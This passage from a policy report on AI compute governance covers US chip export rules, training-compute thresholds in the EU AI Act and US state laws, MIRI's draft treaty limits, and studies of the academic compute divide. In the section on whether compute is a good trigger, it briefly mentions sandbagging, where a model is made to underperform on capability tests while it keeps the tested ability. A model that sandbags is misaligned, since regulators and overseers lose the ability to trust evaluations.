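The framework therefore counted a country's total purchases as well as scoring each chip, an approach GAO had pointed towards 25 years earlier when it warned about clusters. It also used TPP for small orders. According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, exporters using one of the framework's exceptions had to notify BIS of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

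The framework also restricted the export of trained models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the restriction initially covered the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, a threshold that some American laws also use for domestic obligations. Models whose parameters anyone can download were exempt. If a company may not export the chips, it makes sense to also stop it from exporting a model that took months to train on them.

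The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, after protests from industry and allied governments. The caps never took effect, though BIS did not formally repeal them until November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept a separate rule from the same week in January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) works only if someone knows a chip's true score, and a factory making a chip for another company may have only the designer's claim about it. The rule requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are over the limit unless there is good evidence otherwise.

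### The line at 21,000

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to selected Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into regulations on 15 January. BIS would now review licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

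For the H200, about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit gives

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

which is a quarter below the line. AMD's chip performs about 1,300 trillion, so

1,300 × 16 = 20,800

or 1 per cent below it. AMD's unrounded figure of 1,307 trillion brings the score to about 20,900 and halves the margin. The MI325X is also close to the bandwidth limit, with about 6,000 gigabytes a second. With the H20, Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the limit. In January 2026 it seems that BIS set the limit to fit chips already on sale.

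The H200 had more than six times the TPP of the H20, so this was a large relaxation. Its conditions mostly concern quantity and use. An exporter must show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' scores. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. For each product, the total TPP sold to China must not exceed half of what American customers have received.

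A cap relative to American sales can be very large. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to sell 500,000 to China. Those chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the basic three-year allocation the diffusion framework would have given a country such as India.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could meanwhile rent computers in Malaysia or Singapore and train on chips that Nvidia could not have shipped to China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had once advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

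The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that starts providing this much computing to such companies later also needs a licence. Exporters must ask for proof that the data centre checks who owns its customers. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops.

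The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Chips going to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added the five new countries because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

The 12 million figure is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats and that matches the formula. This is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, but at 35 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s could perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months.

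BIS also anticipated attempts to split the computing among several sites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that operate as a single pool. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. It could not easily combine them for one large training run, but it could use them to serve customers or run experiments.

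BIS now claims that some of this renting has been illegal since October 2023, when its rules began to bar exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It says this covers data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules the idea that the ban existed for three years without anyone noticing. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

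### Slowing China or speeding up its chipmakers

Supporters of the limits want to deny Chinese companies the computing to match American models. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead. The best evidence that the limits matter is the trouble Chinese companies take to use American chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models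 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. The claim comes from a social media post, so it deserves caution.

Companies' decisions to rent abroad suggest that Chinese chips aren't good substitutes. Huawei's chips also deliver much less computing per watt, judging by Epoch AI's estimates for the Horinger site. But a company that can rent a Blackwell chip in Malaysia still has access to it. The limits on shipping chips may so far have done more to raise Chinese developers' expenses and inconvenience them than to reduce their computing.

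Critics say the limits gave China's chipmakers a protected market. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market and that Chinese firms had worked harder on their own chips since 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit, for a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths of the H200's. TPP doesn't measure software, reliability or how many chips Huawei can make. American officials seem to have accepted part of the critics' argument, since they hoped selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would weaken demand for Chinese ones.

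That plan has a weak point, because Beijing also decides what Chinese companies buy. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese regulators considered requiring companies that wanted H200s to show that they were also buying from Huawei or its Chinese rival Cambricon. Under such a policy, H200 sales would add to China's computing power without taking many orders away from Huawei. Jensen Huang, who repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, also ran Nvidia, which would have made the sales. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that he resigned as chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 over possible export violations.

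Both sides could be right over different periods, since a chip shortage can hold back this year's models while directing money to Chinese chipmakers, who can then make better chips later. The November rule may help show how strong each effect is. Data centres that already provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS will decide applications case by case. If BIS refuses most of them, Chinese developers will have to move much of their work to domestic chips or manage with less computing.

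## Writing a training-compute threshold into law

Unlike export limits, which apply to chips, a compute threshold applies to training runs. A company whose run passes a set number of operations takes on legal duties, such as notifying a government or publishing a safety plan. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained a compute threshold, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at the most powerful models. Drafters must decide which duties the threshold triggers, how high to set it, whether to add other tests, and how to change it later.

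| Instrument | Applies to | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy | In force |
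| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plans and a means of shutting the model down | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
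| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations from developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers, with requirements similar to California's | The same kinds of duty, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws in force or about to take effect as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

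No federal threshold is in force. The Trump administration never enforced the diffusion framework's 10^26 limit on exporting model parameters. According to Tam's *United States*, the administration has preferred voluntary safeguards, and several bipartisan bills are pending in Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but the states may still move faster, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California published recommendations for further safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

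### What the number triggers

Executive Order 14110 used its threshold mainly to get information. A developer planning or carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Heim and Koessler point out that the order did not require these tests, but a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

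The EU set a lower threshold and attached more duties to it. A provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP, or will pass it, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of general-purpose models below that threshold have only lighter duties, which cover documentation and copyright policy. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

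The EU's legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption that a model meets this test, and the provider may then present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on criteria that include its training data, abilities and number of users. This matters for models like DeepSeek-V3, which came close to OpenAI's best with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

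Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger duties that cost little to meet and that a regulator can later lift. They also argue that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. By that principle, the two instruments look reversed, since the EU ties heavier duties to a threshold ten times lower. Heim and Koessler still think the EU's approach fits, because providers can rebut the presumption and the duties, which are set out in codes of practice, can vary with test results. They are less comfortable with security measures that a company can never drop, even after tests show its model is harmless.

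### How high to set it

GPT-4, the best-known large model when Biden signed his order, had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The order set its threshold at 10^26, five times as much, and in December 2023 the EU settled on 10^25, half of GPT-4's total. Heim and Koessler describe the trade-offs in choosing a threshold. One above every existing model focuses attention on the few future models that could have new abilities, but may miss risky models below it. One near the largest existing models lets a government check companies' claims that their current products are safe. A lower one adds a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

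Neither threshold was based on a calculation of risk. The European Commission explained that it chose 10^25 because the figure roughly matched the most advanced models of the time and models above it were not yet well enough understood, in a statement quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The American figure was a starting value that the Commerce Department was to replace and then update regularly. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification in either the EU act or the US order for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. She thinks the order's figures probably influenced the EU's discussion, and that such numbers are hard to change once they are in law.

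Most of the models that led on performance over the next two years took less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which put them below the order's threshold of 10^26. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, probably the first two released models above the threshold, came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Their developers may have had to report the training runs earlier, because the order also covered planned runs.

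The order's separate threshold for biology also had problems. The order set it at 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, because biological models need less compute than general-purpose ones. Models that predict protein structure, for example, take roughly a hundredth as much. Hooker reports that one biological model, xTrimoPGLM, already exceeded the threshold by a factor of six without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set. Heim and Koessler share some of her doubts, noting that there is little evidence of scaling laws in biology, where data quality matters more, and that so many groups can afford a run of this size that a regulator might struggle to oversee them all.

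### Adding a cost or revenue test

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which would have put it below the bill's cost threshold. But their estimate, based on renting H100s at $1.80 an hour, holds only if the chips run at about 70 per cent of their peak speed. At the 35 per cent reached in training Llama 3.1 405B, the same run would cost about $140 million.

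On that estimate, the operation count would have been the binding test for about the first year, and the cost test after that. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so a cost test automatically raises the threshold, measured in operations, by about 40 per cent a year. The largest training runs have grown much faster than that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but mainly requires developers to publish and report. It also considers the company's revenue instead of the model's cost. All developers above the compute threshold have some duties, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must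 also publish a safety framework. New York's legislature first identified large developers by their spending on compute, but the final version of its bill uses the same revenue figure.

A revenue test protects universities and start-ups, as intended, but it doesn't extend the law to models below the compute threshold. A company earning $50 billion a year has no duties under SB 53 for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, because the model doesn't count as a frontier model. The heavier duties also wouldn't apply to a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing.

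Anthropic has proposed a way to cover that laboratory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's June 2026 framework, the basis for its draft federal bill, would cover developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects that this will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

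Sacks would be right about a rule that tested only training compute. By the estimate above, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. But if the bill keeps the framework's company test, a start-up that trained such a model would have no duties until it also earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on research.

### Whether compute is a good trigger

Heim and Koessler argue for a compute threshold partly because developers have to plan large training runs in detail and can work out the number of operations before they start. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still in training. Tests of a model's abilities come too late for that. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check a customer's total without seeing the model or its data. Because compute rises with the cost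 of training, a threshold leaves out most small developers.

Their other main argument is that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect, a practice called sandbagging. But with a given set of methods, cutting compute produces a weaker model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), which Heim co-wrote, adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed and that regulators may have no test ready for.

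Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a rough measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but all three relationships are loose. They therefore want the threshold only to identify models that deserve a closer look. The precautions each model needs would then depend on evaluations. Other fields use thresholds in this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, and American environmental officials begin a full risk assessment only when a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

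Hooker, who then headed Cohere's research laboratory, argues that training compute is too loosely linked to risk to serve even as a filter. Better data, fine-tuning and distillation all improve small models without adding much to their own training compute. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. A compute threshold also doesn't account for safety work, so two models with the same FLOP total fall in the same class even if only one has had safety training. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but a drafter needs to know how much compute it takes for a particular danger to appear, which nobody has forecast reliably.

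Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks, because she compares parameters rather than operations. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only five times as much as Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B still beat a model trained with more compute, and both used well under 10^25 FLOP.

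Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which is to filter models for further evaluation. Those evaluations would detect safety training, for instance. They also think that the harms of smaller models, such as bias or breaches of privacy, call for rules that apply regardless of compute, as most of the EU's do. Hooker would reply that a filter works only if the dangerous models are above the threshold. If small models keep improving, more of the models that need scrutiny will fall below it, and the officials who could have examined them will be busy with larger ones.

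Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues against thresholds partly because they give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute, which makes the thresholds less useful. That is true, but training bills already give developers a far larger reason. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds because the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. That pattern has been weaker since reasoning models arrived.

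Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pre-training to make models better without letting them overtake models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. As a precaution, they suggested that regulators lower the threshold by about one order of magnitude. The gain from reasoning training, about tenfold by Epoch AI's central estimate, would have used up that margin within about a year of their paper.

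The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Hooker would keep compute as one of several measures in an index of risk, and Heim and Koessler would never rely on it alone. They disagree about whether a regulator can safely give little attention to models below the threshold. A law that follows Heim and Koessler needs to let the regulator classify exceptions, as the Commission can for models trained with less than 10^25 operations, and the regulator has to use that power.

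### What happens to a fixed number

Heim and Koessler counted only a handful of models above 10^25 FLOP in July 2024, and Epoch AI had found 30 by April 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028. They expected the world's AI computing to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would train models for release. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions and got these medians.

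| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Models above 10^27 | Released that year within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 15 |

The ranges are wide. For 2028, 90% of the simulations gave between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning checked the method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count was within their ranges, but they had fitted the method to data from the same years, which weakens the test. The database they used also leaves out many less notable models, so the true counts could be higher.

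In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's forecast ends in 2028, and its median rises by a smaller factor each year. Extending that pattern to 2030 gives roughly 180 models, similar to Epoch AI's projection.

The number of models with legal duties will differ from these counts. The EU cannot regulate a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, and it is unclear whether all image and video generators count as general-purpose models. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. A few developers release most of the large models, so a regulator would deal with far fewer companies than models. Even so, an office that planned for a handful of cases in 2024 would have to handle dozens of new ones every year.

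### Raising the number, or replacing it

The simplest response is to raise the threshold. On the median forecast, raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81, and raising it to 10^27 would leave 27. The Commission has the power to do this, and by law it must consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 will match one trained five years earlier with about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 120 times GPT-4's total. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't change what that model can do. Heim and Koessler say that regulators who raise the threshold to limit the burden on companies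 accept more risk. They also think regulators should consider how well society can cope. If hospitals, banks and power companies get better at resisting AI-assisted attacks, the same model becomes less dangerous.

Kumar and Manning examine a threshold set relative to the largest model trained so far. Every three months, for example, a regulator could look up that model's training compute and cover any new model that uses at least a tenth as much. Their median estimate of the number of models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year, which would make it much easier for the regulator to plan staff and budgets. Developers would still know in advance whether a run would count. But a company's duties would depend on what its rivals train. If one laboratory trained a model with twenty times the compute of any other, everyone else's next models would fall out of scope without becoming any safer. The regulator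 would also need to know the largest model's compute, which companies often keep private.

Hooker's version ranks models by several measures, including compute and tests for the dangers that worry a government, and covers the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's releases. She compares it with the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and so rises with wages. Her method also catches small models with dangerous abilities. However, a regulator can only rank models that somebody has tested, so developers of ordinary models would have to supply results too, and a model's rank would be uncertain until the year's other models had been released.

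Heim and Koessler see capability tests as a second stage after a compute threshold, not a replacement for it, even though tests alone would come closest to measuring what regulators care about. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answers a lot, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. Heim and Koessler also advise regulators against using effective compute, which looks like a compromise between training compute and capability tests. It depends on which test is chosen as the yardstick, and outsiders would need a company's confidential methods to check it.

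A rule based on the company would remove the need to classify each model. It would cover a developer's internal models and systems like GPT-5, which very likely took less compute than its predecessor. It would also stay useful if developers moved most of their compute from training to inference. But it would miss a small organisation with a dangerous model. None of the laws in the table relies on company size alone, and Anthropic's framework also keeps a test for model size.

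### Compute spent after training

A model can also become more capable by thinking longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's voluntary code, and finds that none places any duty on inference compute. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model can try a problem many times or reason for longer. This hundredfold reduction is at the top of Epoch AI's range for reasoning training and longer answers combined, so it is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

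Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, thinks inference scaling could break the training-compute approach. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers adding inference compute to the total, but then a model's legal class would depend on how someone used it. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a customer's question and above it when it spends a week on one problem. He suggests that a law might instead keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and add a second, lower one. The lower threshold would replace the higher one unless it had a further condition, such as reasoning training, which the drafter would also need to define.

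Extra inference compute can't make a model trained well below the threshold arbitrarily capable. Ord notes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might make little use of most of it, and that researchers have to do a lot of work to get past such plateaus.

Ansari proposes regulating inference where it happens. He examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models, and judged that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. Cloud companies could, for example, keep records of who runs very large inference jobs. But none of the 20 was adequate against a government with strong technical skills that ran the models itself. Checking individual requests would also raise privacy problems that counting the compute used in a training run does not.

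### A treaty with much lower limits

All of these laws allow a developer to train a model of any size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, has drafted an international agreement that would not. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* sets out the limits:

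| Training compute | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declared and approved in advance, then monitored |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Under MIRI's draft, training a new model with as much compute as GPT-3 would need approval, and training one with as much as DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal. DeepSeek used some 7 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, about a fifth as much as for pre-training and seven times MIRI's post-training limit. People could keep using existing models and continue to train them up to the post-training limit. The draft leaves room for exceptions, such as those for medical technology or self-driving cars.

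MIRI set its thresholds far below the compute used for today's largest models, even though it doesn't think those models are dangerous in the relevant sense. Its main reason is that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws can't answer this because they predict loss and assume fixed algorithms and data. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It also expected the agreement to take effect only one or two years later, when a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be considerably more capable than one is today.

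Whether this limit is excessive depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely would see the limit as an enormous loss, since it would prevent anyone from training a new model as large as those that hundreds of millions of people use. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would waste much of AI's value, but thinks too high a limit would be far worse. Drafters who only want companies to report their plans can correct a wrong number later, but if a ban is meant to prevent an irreversible disaster, they might not be able to correct a limit that was too high.

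The draft also addresses Hooker's objection that a fixed number loses its meaning as algorithms improve, and does so more directly than any existing law. MIRI would restrict research on better algorithms as well, and the monitors of approved runs would allow only methods that existed before the agreement. If this worked, 10^24 FLOP would continue to produce models of roughly the same ability. But governments would have to police research papers and experiments, which is far more intrusive than counting operations.

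A limit of 10^24 FLOP is hard to enforce. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a cluster that is difficult to hide, but one of 10^24 needs only about 1,000 chips. The draft would therefore require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, though MIRI doubts that anyone could do this reliably. It calculates that 16 H100s running constantly at full 16-bit speed would take 730 days to reach the prohibited level. At 35 per cent utilisation, they would need almost six years to reach that level and about three weeks to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP.

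## Finding out who lacks compute

Few researchers outside the largest companies could train a model large enough to legally count as a frontier model. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called this uneven access to computing power the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. Researchers have measured it mainly by counting models and papers and by asking people what hardware they can use.

### Counting models

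*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) sorted 650 notable models by the kind of organisation that built them, then examined the 25 per cent that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories built about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built about 81 per cent of them in 2022.

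The gap was widest for language models and image generators. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that came out in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and universities working alone built one. The largest model of this type from a university-led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, was trained using supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but still used less than 1 per cent of the compute of industry's largest.

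Newer shares come from a yearly Stanford University report that relies on Epoch AI's list of notable models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) attributes nearly 90 per cent of 2024's notable models to industry, up from 60 per cent in 2023. United Nations University puts industry's share for 2025 at over 90 per cent. These percentages cover all notable models, not just the largest quarter, so they don't continue the series that reached 81 per cent in 2022.

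Epoch AI's list of notable models doesn't represent AI research as a whole, because its curators select models that set a record, mattered historically or drew many citations. A model's loss falls predictably as compute grows, so a bigger training run is one of the surest ways to set a record. Since universities don't have customers as companies do, Besiroglu and colleagues dropped models that qualified only because many people used them or because of where a company had deployed them, but the remaining criteria still favour large models.

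Allen and Taufer (2026) note in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that Epoch AI identified no notable model from a university in 2024. The investment firm BOND repeats the Stanford report's caution that this doesn't mean universities produced nothing notable, because academic papers can take years to gain recognition. This delay may explain part of the rise in industry's share from 60 to nearly 90 per cent in one year, as the academic models of 2023 had an extra year to collect citations.

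How the list assigns credit also matters. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30 per cent of its authors come from academia and at least 30 per cent from industry. A company team with a quarter of its authors at universities would normally count as industry.

Counts of models show who builds the record-setting systems, but not how much compute everyone else has or whether a university that trained no large model wanted to. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that academic research covers more varied questions, many of which need little computing.

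### Counting papers

Ahmed and Wahed studied who publishes at the leading conferences, where computer scientists present most of their important work. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 conferences held between 2000 and 2019, ten in AI and 47 in other areas, such as software engineering.

Companies might have been publishing more in every field, so comparing AI papers before and after the rise of deep learning could mislead. Ahmed and Wahed therefore treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as an unexpected event that made GPUs valuable in AI research and changed little elsewhere in computer science. They then estimated how many papers each group would have published at the AI conferences without it. In effect, they combined other conferences into a blend that closely matched an AI conference until 2012, then followed that blend afterwards. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual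 number of papers and the number in the blend.

The table shows that effect in papers per AI conference per year. The middle column counts a whole paper for a group if any author belongs to the group, and the last column divides each paper among its authors.

| Group | Whole papers | Papers divided among authors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 of the world's largest technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
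| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear effect | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear effect | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

A negative figure means fewer papers than the estimate, so a university could publish more each year and still have one. The pattern held up in several checks. As expected, the effect disappeared when Ahmed and Wahed ran the same analysis on software engineering conferences or moved the date of the shock to 2009. The results were similar when they used rankings from 2011, before deep learning could have influenced them.

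The design is good evidence that deep learning changed who publishes, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. After 2012, large private datasets and people who knew how to train neural networks became more valuable at the same time as GPUs. Companies also hired those people, and Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018.

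One study tried to isolate the effect of compute by testing whether each group's papers rose or fell with OpenAI's yearly figures for the largest training runs. But those figures give only one number per year for the whole field, so salaries, datasets or anything else that grew over the same years could produce the same correlation.

The top 50 universities gained almost as many papers as the technology companies with much less compute of their own, which also suggests that hardware was not the only factor. Their joint papers with companies rose by about 26 per conference per year, roughly two-thirds of their total gain. A well-known department could use a company's computers by supplying the researchers, and lower-ranked departments did this far less often.

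Some gaps also predate the demand for GPUs. Of the 55 historically Black colleges and universities on Ahmed and Wahed's list, only 24 had published at the AI conferences in twenty years. Together they produced 260 papers, 157 of them from one university. The rise of deep learning had no detectable effect on their output, perhaps because it was already low.

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware that authors reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the main AI conferences. On average, teams with a company author used hardware about five times as powerful as teams without one. About 30 per cent of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, while others had much the same as a university group. Because the study covers only published papers, it leaves out experiments that researchers couldn't afford to run.

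### Asking researchers

Surveys can find those missing experiments if the right people answer. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) and *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) both surveyed AI researchers about their hardware.

| | Lee and colleagues | Khandelwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2021 | April 2024 |
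| Respondents | 312 language researchers, about a quarter of them in industry | 50 academics at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students |
| Recruitment | Mass email to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and Twitter | Word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels |
| Hardware | 62% had fewer than eight GPUs | Typically four GPUs for days at a time |
| Unmet need | 57% had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year | 66% rated their access at 3 out of 5 or lower |

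Neither sample is random. People who are short of GPUs have more reason to answer a survey about GPUs. Lee and colleagues warn that their results are "more indicative than representative".

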